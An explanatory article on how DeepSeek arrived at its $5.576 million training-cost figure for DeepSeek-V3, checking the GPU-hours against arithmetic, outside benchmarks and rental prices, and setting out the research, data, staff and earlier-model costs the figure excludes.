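# Misleading AI training-cost figures and the claims built on them

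## What training a large language model involves and what it costs

In December 2024 the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a large language model (a program that generates text). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which is the number of hours the company's chips ran multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", so the figure covers only part of the cost of building a leading AI model, though many people took it for the whole. How large a part depends on how developers make such a model and which expenses count as costs.

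### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The model calculates which token is likely to follow a sequence of tokens by doing arithmetic with its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. Training is the process of adjusting these parameters.

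Training begins with a long phase called pre-training. The training program runs an enormous amount of text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for this phase. The resulting base model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training makes the base model usable. DeepSeek first trained its base model on about 1.5 million prompts paired with suitable responses. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to the same question and a scoring system rates each one. The training algorithm then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A simple rule can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a second model has to score an essay. Developers also use reinforcement learning to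 make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

The amount of arithmetic in pre-training grows with the number of tokens and the number of parameters used for each token. A "dense" model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters, in this case 405 billion, for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called "experts", and a routing step picks eight of them for each token, plus one shared expert that every token uses. As a result, each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. This reduces arithmetic but not memory, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters. They also have to send tokens back and forth constantly to reach the right experts.

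### From the first experiment to the released model

Nobody can determine by reasoning alone which design or data will give the best model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company built the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, reports that training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though one would expect such papers to be excellent training material. Teams therefore run tests called ablation experiments. They start from a design that has already worked for someone else, train small versions of it, and change one thing at a time. The standard test model for SmolLM3's design had 1 billion parameters and trained on 45 billion tokens, compared with 11 trillion for the final model, and the team ran more than 100 ablations.

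Ablations can be large. DeepSeek tested whether training V3 to predict two tokens ahead instead of one would help. It trained a pair of models, with and without the change, at 15.7 billion parameters, and then a second pair at 228.7 billion parameters on 540 billion tokens each. DeepSeek's cost statement excludes all of these runs.

Developers also have to prepare the training data. For its Olmo 3 family of models, the Allen Institute for AI converted academic PDFs into plain text, removed duplicates across trillions of tokens, and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Choosing the mix takes separate experiments. Some training data is generated by other models, which also uses chip time. DeepSeek, for example, generated V3's reasoning examples with an internal version of its reasoning model R1.

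Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3's main run after 1 trillion tokens because of a fault that the small tests had not revealed. The restart and debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip, or GPU, in use for one hour). Together with the ablations, this brought the compute used outside the main run to 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run itself. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that larger companies also train entire models that they never release. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved state during V3's run, but this covers only the run that produced the released model.

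The final training run comes once the recipe is settled. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter version. That took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs: 47 for pre-training, including two short extra stages with selected data and longer documents, and nine for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Even this stage included some experimentation. In post-training, the team tried four learning rates (how far each step moves the parameters) side by side, because theory gives little guidance on the right one. It also lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to instability. The 56 days include all of this, but another developer might count only the run that succeeded.

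Once a model is released, running it for users also costs money. DeepSeek published V3's parameters for anyone to download, and it also runs the model itself. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the smallest installation for generating replies uses 320 chips, and processing the prompts takes at least 32 more. This cost continues for as long as people use the model. It is not part of the training cost, although the same chips can be used for both training and serving.

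### DeepSeek, High-Flyer and the chips

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015. High-Flyer funded the company and, unusually for a fund, had a great many AI chips. Liang was buying them in quantity by 2021, and reportedly obtained 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the United States restricted their sale to China. DeepSeek's first big round of outside investment came only in May 2026. For V3 it used what it calls "our cluster" of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, so the $2 rent is an assumption, and DeepSeek did not actually pay $5.576 million in rent.

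Arguments about that figure often involve four Nvidia chips. The oldest, the A100, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained with A100s, uses this value to estimate compute. The A100's successor, the H100, reaches about 989 trillion. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. It matches the H100's peak speed but has slower connections between chips. The H20, which followed when tighter controls barred the H800, is far slower at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it is better suited to serving users than to training.

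Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model reached about 41% on H100s. For pre-training on H800s, Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35%, because data moves more slowly in and between these chips. Slow data transfer especially affects mixture-of-experts models, whose chips constantly exchange data. DeepSeek's engineers put much of their effort into overlapping communication with computation so that the chips would not sit idle. The amount of computation in a GPU-hour therefore varies. At equal utilisation, an A100 does about a third as much arithmetic per hour as an H800, and two teams with identical chips can get quite different amounts of work out of them.

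The main dates are these:

- December 2024: DeepSeek releases V3 and publishes the $5.576 million figure.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model that it made by further training of V3's base model. The $5.576 million does not cover that further training.
- 27 January 2025: Nvidia's share price falls steeply, about a month after the cost figure appeared.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek releases a preview of V4. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog (Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*).

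### Four answers to "what did it cost?"

Developers often report a single dollar figure, calculated by multiplying GPU-hours by the market rental price per GPU-hour. Ettinger and colleagues cite DeepSeek's $5.576 million as an example. This figure is useful to someone who already has the finished recipe and the data and wants to know what it would cost to repeat the final training run on rented chips. It also makes runs easy to compare, because it takes only two inputs. It is a poor guide to what the developer spent if the developer owns its chips.

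An owner would ask how much of the equipment the run used up. The chips are still there afterwards, but they are worth less, because newer ones do more work per dollar. In an influential set of estimates, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assume a rate of decline that leaves a chip with about 72% of its purchase price after one year. They then charge each run with its share of the loss:

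amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chips lose value. Before electricity, an hour of training costs about 37 cents for every $10,000 of chip value, which includes the chip's share of servers and networking. By this method, the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $40 million. Across the models in the study, estimates from rental prices were about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues expected that gap because large developers either own their hardware or negotiate private rates.

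The same study puts the purchase price of the equipment used to train GPT-4 at $800 million, twenty times the amortised cost of the run. This capital expenditure indicates how much money a company needs before it can start. Charging all of it to one model would be a mistake, because the chips are later used for other work.

A competitor that doesn't know how the model was trained must pay for research compute, staff and data on top of the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortised hardware for GPT-4 cost $90 million, counting experiments, evaluation and fine-tuning as well as the final run. Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29 to 49% of total development cost for the four models they examined. They left out the cost of acquiring data. They also had little evidence on experiments, and assumed that development as a whole takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation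 of the final run. More recent evidence suggests a higher multiple. Morrison (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that experiments, failed runs and ablations took 82.2% of all the computation behind the Olmo 3 family, so the total was more than five times the computation used for everything else.

This third measure would be difficult to apply even with better records, because models can share the same research. DeepSeek-V3 reuses the attention mechanism and arrangement of experts from the company's previous model, DeepSeek-V2, and the cost of the research behind them could be assigned to V2, to V3, or to both in some proportion. Denain and Wu avoid this problem by comparing periods instead of models. They compare what a company spent on research compute over a year with the cost of the final runs for the models it released over a year starting one quarter later. This gives a sound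 ratio for the company, but not the cost of any particular model.

Investors usually want the broadest figure, the company's total spending, which shows how much it takes to keep making such models. The research group Epoch AI divides this total into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. For Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, Epoch AI infers total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025 from a projected loss of $5.2 billion on $4.5 billion of revenue. Comparing $5.576 million with such a total means comparing about two months of computation with a year of running a company, including salaries and the computing used to serve customers.

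## How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

The $5.576 million figure comes from a table in the introduction to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The table lists three stages of training, the H800 GPU-hours each took, and the cost at $2 per GPU-hour. The version below adds a last column, which divides the GPU-hours by the 2,048 chips in the cluster.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 2,048 chips |
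|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 54.2 days |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | 56.7 days |

Alongside the table, DeepSeek writes that these costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3". They exclude earlier research and ablations, as well as the training of the R1-type model that generated V3's reasoning examples.

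Pre-training makes up 96% of the total, so the total is about as reliable as the pre-training row. DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the 2,664,000 GPU-hours in that row. This suggests that DeepSeek multiplied a rounded rate by the number of tokens rather than adding up logged hours. If so, the total may leave out time lost to hardware faults. A 10% loss would add about $0.5 million.

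Context extension taught the model to handle long documents. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on sequences of up to about 4,000 tokens, then trained it for 1,000 steps on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on sequences of up to 128,000. The batch sizes in the report imply that these last two phases used about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% as many as in pre-training, but they took 4% of the GPU-hours. Each token took about five times as many GPU-hours as in pre-training. Some increase is expected because the attention mechanism relates every token to all the earlier ones in its sequence, and this work grows with the sequence's length.

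The 5,000 hours for post-training look very low. At the pre-training rate, they would cover about 28 billion tokens. That is plenty for fine-tuning on 1.5 million examples, but it leaves less room for reinforcement learning, in which the model also has to generate its answers. The table does not break these hours down further. Even if post-training had taken ten times as long, though, the total would rise by only $90,000.

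### Counting the arithmetic

There is a way to test the pre-training hours without relying on DeepSeek's account of them. It starts from the amount of arithmetic that the run required, which researchers measure in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point). The usual estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

When the model makes a prediction, each active parameter (one that it uses for the token in question) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. Nvidia's technical report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) applies the same rule to mixture-of-experts models. For V3 this gives:

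6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The reported 2.664 million GPU-hours equal about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing the number of training operations by that time gives an average of about 343 trillion operations per second for each GPU.

The implied utilisation is 35% when measured against the H800's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. That is lower than the 41% that the Olmo 3 team reached with a dense model on H100s, and at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for H800s. But DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which the chip can process twice as fast. Utilisation was only 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak of about 1,980 trillion. The fairest peak to measure against is somewhere between the two, since DeepSeek kept some sensitive steps, including attention, at higher precision.

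If DeepSeek had understated its hours by a large factor, the implied utilisation would be suspiciously high. Even running at full 8-bit speed with no idle time, the chips would have needed about 460,000 GPU-hours for this much arithmetic, at a cost of $0.9 million. DeepSeek reported nearly six times as many hours.

The rule of six gives 222 billion FLOP per token for V3, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another in the attention mechanism. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's own engineers, includes that work and gives 250 billion. It reports a speed of 385 trillion operations per second per chip, or 39% of the 16-bit peak. It also gives a second value of 44%, using a convention that counts attention between a token and the later tokens it is not allowed to use.

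The same paper reports that one training step on 2,048 chips took 19.9 seconds. According to the technical report, a full-sized step processed 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens each. At that speed, the cluster would process 273 billion tokens a day and use 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, the rate DeepSeek had published five months earlier. The two documents agree closely, but both come from DeepSeek. Zhao and colleagues took their measurement while comparing two ways of wiring the cluster, so it measures normal running speed and cannot show how many hours the original run took from start to finish.

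### Why the run took as long as it did

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some commentators suggested that the company had hidden its true costs. Epoch AI checked the claim with the same kind of calculation and found it implausible, judging the reported numbers to be "if anything high" for a model of this design. It estimated utilisation at 23% of the 8-bit peak, because it assumed that DeepSeek had a slower version of the H800, with a peak of 1,500 trillion operations a second. The speed and percentage that Zhao and colleagues later published imply the faster version, so 17% is the better estimate. This correction strengthens Epoch AI's argument, because the chips were further from their limit than it had thought.

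Epoch AI's main puzzle was why the run had needed so many hours. The explanation is the traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so most tokens had to travel to other chips and back in almost every layer. Epoch AI estimated how long this would take without any special optimization. The model represents each token as 7,168 numbers of two bytes each. Sending these to eight experts in each of 58 layers, for 14.8 trillion tokens, means moving about 10²⁰ bytes. If every chip received data over the network between servers at 50 gigabytes a second, this alone would take more than 11 days. The results then have to be sent back, and calculating the adjustments to the parameters creates similar traffic. All this communication could easily have taken longer than the 55 days of the entire run.

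DeepSeek reduced the time lost to communication between chips in several ways. It limited each token to experts in at most four servers, because connections within a server are about three times as fast as those between servers. It sent some of the data as 8-bit numbers, which halved its size, and overlapped much of the remaining traffic with calculation. These measures left less of each chip for calculation, because DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, or about 15%, to manage communication. Zhao and colleagues found that each chip also spent about a tenth of every step waiting for other chips to finish their part.

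All this makes a utilisation of 35 to 39% of the 16-bit peak believable. It is a good result for a model that is difficult to train, and DeepSeek described in detail how it achieved this. The 8-bit arithmetic also helped, because it let the chips work faster than 16-bit arithmetic alone would have.

### Measurements and formulas from outside DeepSeek

The best evidence from outside DeepSeek comes from Nvidia, whose engineers tested their training software on V3. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports a speed of 1,412 tokens per second per chip on 1,024 H100s. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.9 million GPU-hours, or $5.8 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's rate was about 1,540 tokens per second per chip, so its reported hours are about 9% lower.

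Nvidia was not faster, even though the H100 has better connections. Nvidia's software has to work for many models, while DeepSeek wrote its own and tuned it to this model and cluster. Nvidia also describes its results as a snapshot that it expects to improve. On the other hand, the benchmark had an advantage over real training, because Nvidia forced the routing step to give every expert the same number of tokens. In real training, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the rest have to wait for them.

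The benchmark is not completely independent of DeepSeek, because Nvidia used DeepEP, software that DeepSeek had published, for the traffic between chips. This does not weaken the test much, since Nvidia ran the software on its own machines and measured the speed itself. A gap of 9% between two teams with different software is small, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have greatly understated the hours if the number of tokens is correct.

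William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took a more theoretical route. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, derives the cost of training from the dimensions of a model:

FLOP per token ≈ layers × (36 × width² + 6 × context length × width)

The width is the number of values that represent each token (7,168 for V3), and the context length is the number of tokens in a sequence. V3 has 61 layers. Press arrived at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which he converted to about 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million. Comparing this with the reported 2.8 million hours and $5.6 million, he concluded that V3 follows the same scaling laws as other models. Most of the difference in dollars comes from the price per GPU-hour. Press assumed that a chip costs $10,000 a year, or $1.14 an hour, and left out most operating costs.

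The close match in hours is partly luck. Press assumed that DeepSeek did most of the training with sequences of 32,000 tokens, but the technical report gives a maximum of 4,000 for pre-training, so his estimate was too high. He also counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip makers count them as two when stating a chip's speed, which made his estimate too low. With both errors corrected, his formula gives 247 billion FLOP per token, almost the same as the 250 billion that Zhao and colleagues report. The total rises to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 3.4 million GPU-hours at the speed Press assumed, 300 trillion operations a second. That is about a quarter more than DeepSeek's pre-training took. His formula therefore supports the amount of arithmetic well but the hours much less, because the hours depend on a speed he assumed rather than measured.

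### The price of an hour

DeepSeek gives no source for the other half of the calculation, the hourly price of $2 per GPU. The total is proportional to this price, so each ten-cent difference changes it by about $279,000. The same training would cost $4.2 million at $1.50 an hour and $8.4 million at $3.

It is hard to establish what an H800 would have cost to rent in late 2024. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.35 an hour in October 2024 for a group of chips released between 2020 and 2023. The group includes the H100 but also slower and cheaper chips such as the A100, so the median is only weak evidence that $2 an hour was not unusually low.

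Rental prices since then are easier to find for the H100, a close relative of the H800, and they have risen. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices for mid-October 2026: $2.74, from an index of transactions at specialised cloud companies, and $3.53, the median of 36 advertised prices. The table multiplies DeepSeek's 2,788,000 GPU-hours by these and the other prices.

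| Price per GPU-hour | Where the price comes from | Cost of training V3 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.14 | Assumption by Press, mostly the purchase of the chip | $3.2 million |
| $1.50 | Example of a lower rent | $4.2 million |
| $2.00 | DeepSeek's assumption | $5.6 million |
| $2.74 | H100 transactions, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $7.6 million |
| $3.00 | Example of a higher rent | $8.4 million |
| $3.53 | Advertised H100 prices, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $9.8 million |

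Rents can also change quickly. On the trading platform Ornn, the price of an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September 2026, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. A rise of $0.59 an hour would add $1.6 million to the cost of V3, even if DeepSeek trained it in the same way. GPU-hours are therefore more informative than dollars when the chips are similar, and a dollar figure means little without the hourly price next to it. DeepSeek gives that price in the caption of its table.

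### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can check the model's size because DeepSeek published its parameters. Epoch AI did so using the file that describes the model's structure. The model has 58 layers with 256 experts each, and each expert consists of three tables of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. Together, the experts account for about 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The published design also specifies how many experts each token uses, which determines the number of active parameters. An outsider with the right chips can measure how fast such a model trains, as Nvidia did.

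Outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens it was trained on. A finished model contains no record of how much text went into it, and nobody outside DeepSeek has seen the logs that would show how long the chips ran. Dario Amodei draws the same distinction in a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he accepts the $6 million "at face value" but adds that outsiders cannot be completely sure of it. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and wrote the essay to argue for strict controls on chip sales to China. He had reasons to attack the number if he thought it was false, but he disputed only the comparisons that people made with it. That is some evidence for the figure, although he had no more access to DeepSeek's records than any other outsider.

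The calculation limits how wrong the figure could be. If pre-training had really cost ten times as much, about $53 million at $2 an hour, DeepSeek would have had to train on 148 trillion tokens, run its chips at 3.5% of their 16-bit peak, or do some combination of the two. A speed that low would contradict Nvidia's measurements. That many tokens would be extraordinary, whereas Epoch AI considers the reported 14.8 trillion reasonable and in line with other models of this scale. Press cites a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion for V3, though the rule comes from dense models and is only a rough guide for a mixture-of-experts model.

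A smaller misstatement would be much harder to detect. If DeepSeek had used 20 trillion tokens, for example, pre-training would have cost $7.2 million instead of $5.3 million, and none of the checks above would have revealed it. But an error of this size would matter less than the choice of hourly price, which can put the total anywhere from about $3 million to almost $10 million.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* accepts GPU-hours as a useful measure of how efficiently a developer trains, but calls it "deceptive" to treat the rental cost of the final run as the cost of the model. It guesses that experiments for pre-training alone took two to four times the reported computation. That criticism is fair when someone presents $5.576 million as the cost of developing V3, which DeepSeek's own report does not do. The figure is credible as the price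 of repeating the final training run on H800s rented at $2 an hour. The arithmetic is right, the implied speed is well within what the chips can do, and an outside benchmark comes within 10% of the reported pre-training hours, though this assessment still depends on trusting the number of tokens DeepSeek reported.

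## The research, failed runs, data and staff left out of the figure

DeepSeek's cost table leaves out the experiments, earlier models, training data and staff that V3 needed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* contains enough detail to estimate some of them, and other developers' accounts give an idea of the rest.

### Experiments on the design

DeepSeek describes three sets of large ablation experiments for V3. One is the test of predicting two tokens ahead. Another compared two ways of keeping all the experts busy. DeepSeek had used a penalty for V2 that discourages uneven loads but can make the model worse, while the new method steers tokens away from overloaded experts. The third set compared 8-bit with 16-bit arithmetic. Each set consisted of two models with about 16 billion parameters, each trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and two with about 230 billion parameters. The rule of six gives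 the amount of arithmetic used to train them.

| Experiment | Tokens for each larger model | FLOP for all four models | Compared with V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-token prediction | 540 billion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Balancing the experts | 578 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 6% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | about 900 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ | 8% |

Together these experiments took about 19% as much arithmetic as V3's pre-training. At the final run's speed and $2 an hour, they would have cost about $1 million. The actual cost may have been lower if the sets shared some models, or higher because 16-bit training is slower.

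The larger models account for about four fifths of this. They were probably worth the money, because results from small models can fail to hold for large ones. Predicting two tokens raised the small model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 50.0 to 53.3, but lowered the large model's score from 67.5 to 66.6. It raised both models' scores on a programming test.

DeepSeek must have run many more experiments than it published, probably on much smaller models. Hugging Face reports that the makers of Kimi K2, another large Chinese model, ran some of their tests on a version with 0.5 billion active parameters instead of 32 billion, so each token took about a 64th of the arithmetic. Each such test costs little, but Interconnects says it is common to run thousands of them. It guesses that experiments for V3's pre-training took two to four times the reported computation, which would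 put their cost at $11 million to $21 million.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, trains models at the Allen Institute for AI but was not working from DeepSeek's records. The institute later published measurements that support the lower end of the range. For Olmo 3, Morrison reports 2.8 million GPU-hours of development work on pre-training, about 2.2 times as much as the final pre-training runs used.

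### Failed and unreleased runs

DeepSeek reports one failed experiment, in which it tried a coarser way of rounding certain values to 8 bits. Training broke down in a model with about 16 billion parameters, trained on some 300 billion tokens. Because the model was small, the experiment would have cost only about $7,000 at V3's training speed. A failure in the final run is much more expensive. Restarting and debugging SmolLM3 took a sixth as many GPU-hours as its main run.

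Developers sometimes finish models that they never release. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) lists the completed training runs for an earlier series of Allen Institute models. Six of those models were internal experiments that the institute did not release, and they used about 9% of the electricity for the completed runs. The institute counted them as training, separately from 813 development runs. If DeepSeek completed or abandoned a large model on the way to V3, the $5.576 million would not include its cost, and outsiders could not see that cost.

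### Earlier models

The most important design element V3 took from V2 is the attention mechanism. When a language model writes, it stores some values for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. Standard attention in a model of V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V2's method compresses them to 576, which greatly reduces the memory needed to serve users. V3 also uses V2's method for extending the model to long documents. Its reinforcement learning method came from an earlier DeepSeek project on mathematics. DeepSeek had also learned from work on a programming model that it could safely train V3 to fill gaps in the middle of a text.

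V2 has 21 billion active parameters, and Hugging Face gives its training data as 8.1 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 31% of V3's. At V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost $1.7 million. V2 may well have trained more slowly, since DeepSeek developed its 8-bit training and much of its communication software for V3.

This estimate covers V2's final run and leaves out the research behind the new attention mechanism, which may have cost more than the run. V2's run still helped V3 by showing that the design works in a large model. V2.5, an updated version of V2, also generated some of V3's training data.

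### The reasoning model that helped to train V3

V3 learned part of its skill in mathematics and programming by distillation, meaning that DeepSeek trained it on the outputs of another model, the internal version of R1. R1's answers were accurate but often too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek did not copy them unchanged into V3's training data.

DeepSeek first trained specialist models for areas such as programming and mathematics. Each specialist was trained on two versions of each example. One paired the problem with its original answer, and the other paired it with R1's answer and added instructions to reflect and check the work. During reinforcement learning, the specialist learned to combine the two styles, until it checked its work even without the instructions. DeepSeek then had the specialists generate answers, filtered out the poor ones, and used the rest to fine-tune V3.

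DeepSeek tested the effect on V2.5. Training on the specialists' answers raised the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 74.6 to 83.2 and nearly doubled the average length of the answers. The score on a programming test rose from 31.1 to 37.4.

The cost of the internal version of R1 is unknown. Interconnects takes that version to be R1-Lite, an earlier and smaller relative of R1. Olmo 3 gives some idea of the possible scale, because the Allen Institute recorded every stage of making a reasoning version with 32 billion parameters. The last round of reinforcement learning took 95,900 GPU-hours, about 19 times the figure listed for all of V3's post-training. Morrison explains that the model wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average, and that the chips updating the parameters spent about three quarters of their time waiting for it to finish.

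At $2 an hour, this last round cost about $190,000. Reinforcement learning for the whole Olmo 3 family, including experiments, took 1.4 million GPU-hours, or $2.8 million. DeepSeek's reasoning model could have cost more or less than that, but the comparison suggests it cost much more than the $10,000 the table gives for V3's post-training.

### Data

For V3, DeepSeek refined its data processing to remove more duplicates, raised the proportion of mathematics and programming, and added more languages, but it does not say what this work cost. Some of the cost of data work is chip time for experiments. For Olmo 3, experiments on data mixtures and on the short extra stages after the main pre-training took 2.4 million GPU-hours, 1.6 times as many as all the final runs together. At $2 an hour, they would cost $4.8 million.

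Generating training data with other models adds to the compute. The Allen Institute used 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, an American government supercomputer, to write and filter training examples for Olmo 3. Morrison counts these hours separately because Frontier's AMD chips are so different from the H100, so the 82.2% for development does not include them. The work on Frontier used about as much electricity as all the final runs.

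People are also part of the cost. For creative writing and simple questions, V2.5 drafted the answers and human annotators checked them. The technical report credits about 30 people with data annotation. Developers may also buy or license data, but there is little evidence on what they pay.

### Staff, chips and energy

Cottier and colleagues estimated the staff costs of four models from 2020 to 2023: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They counted the contributors named in each model's paper, from 25 for GPT-3 to 941 for Gemini Ultra. For most of the models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the project, with a range of 5% to 80%. They multiplied this working time by typical American pay, about $330,000 a year including company shares, taxes and benefits.

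To this they added the amortised cost of the chips and servers, for experiments as well as the final run, and the cost of electricity. For electricity, they multiplied the chip-hours by each chip's average power use, an allowance for cooling and other overheads, and the price of power. The results for the four models fell within these ranges:

| Part of development cost | Share of total |
|---|---|
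| Research staff, including company shares | 29–49% |
| Chips, servers and networking | 47–64% |
| Electricity | 2–6% |

The 49% figure for staff is for Gemini Ultra and is probably too high, because its list of contributors is unusually long and Google makes its own chips cheaply. Excluding equity, staff costs fall to between a fifth and a third of the total. The hardware share includes much more than the AI chips. In the final runs that Cottier and colleagues analysed, the chips made up an average of 44% of the cost of hardware and electricity, the rest of the servers 29%, and the network between them 17%.

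These percentages assume that development as a whole used a fairly low multiple of the final run's computation, which Cottier and colleagues based on older models such as GPT-3. Newer studies have found higher multiples, which would give hardware a larger share and staff a smaller one, unless the number of researchers grew as quickly as the computation.

DeepSeek's figure leaves out salaries, though it probably includes electricity, which a rental price normally covers. Interconnects counts 139 technical authors on the V3 paper and guesses, without payroll data, that staff could easily cost more than $10 million a year. Ten million dollars would be about $72,000 per author, far below the American pay in the earlier study. Even at this rate, salaries during the 57 days of the final run would come to $1.6 million, more than a quarter of the $5.576 million figure.

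A few developers publish broader figures. The American company Arcee AI put the cost of its Trinity models at about $20 million, which covers chips, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. The Decoder mentions the $20 million directly after the largest model's 33-day run on 2,048 Nvidia B300s, so a reader could easily mistake it for the cost of that run. Even at $5 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost only about $8 million. Arcee's $20 million is a development budget, so it isn't directly comparable to DeepSeek's $5.6 million, which covers only a final training run.

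### Final runs as a share of research compute

Adding up items like these to reach a total is hard because so many of them are unknown. Denain and Wu instead started with a company's total spending on research compute and estimated how much of it went into final runs. This became possible for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025.

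The companies did not say what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu calculated it from estimates of the arithmetic in each released model:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For most models, the peak speed is the H800's 989 trillion operations a second. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 varies widely with utilisation and the hourly price. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the formula gives $7.4 million for pre-training, compared with the $5.3 million that DeepSeek reported. It gives $4 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $18 million at 15% and $3.

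Denain and Wu used those ranges for utilisation and price in a simulation of 50,000 rounds. Each round drew a random value for each uncertain input and recalculated the costs. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so some draws fell outside them. Within a round, they gave every model the same price and the same utilisation for a given type of training, because they regard these as conditions of the market or the period. This makes the results more uncertain than separate draws would, since an error in one model's cost does not cancel out an error in another's.

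For reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently, the main text gives a utilisation of 5 to 20% but the appendix gives 1 to 10%. The lower range would make those runs two to five times as expensive.

The middle estimates put final training runs at 22.6% of research compute spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. OpenAI's share in 2024 was 9.6%. All three shares are small, even though OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times as large as either of the other companies'.

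OpenAI's share rests on weaker evidence. Epoch AI took the company's spending from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last months of that year are projections. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at $2 billion on research and $5 billion in total. If the costs were not spread, the total would be $4 billion and final runs would make up 12% of it. If they were spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share 8%.

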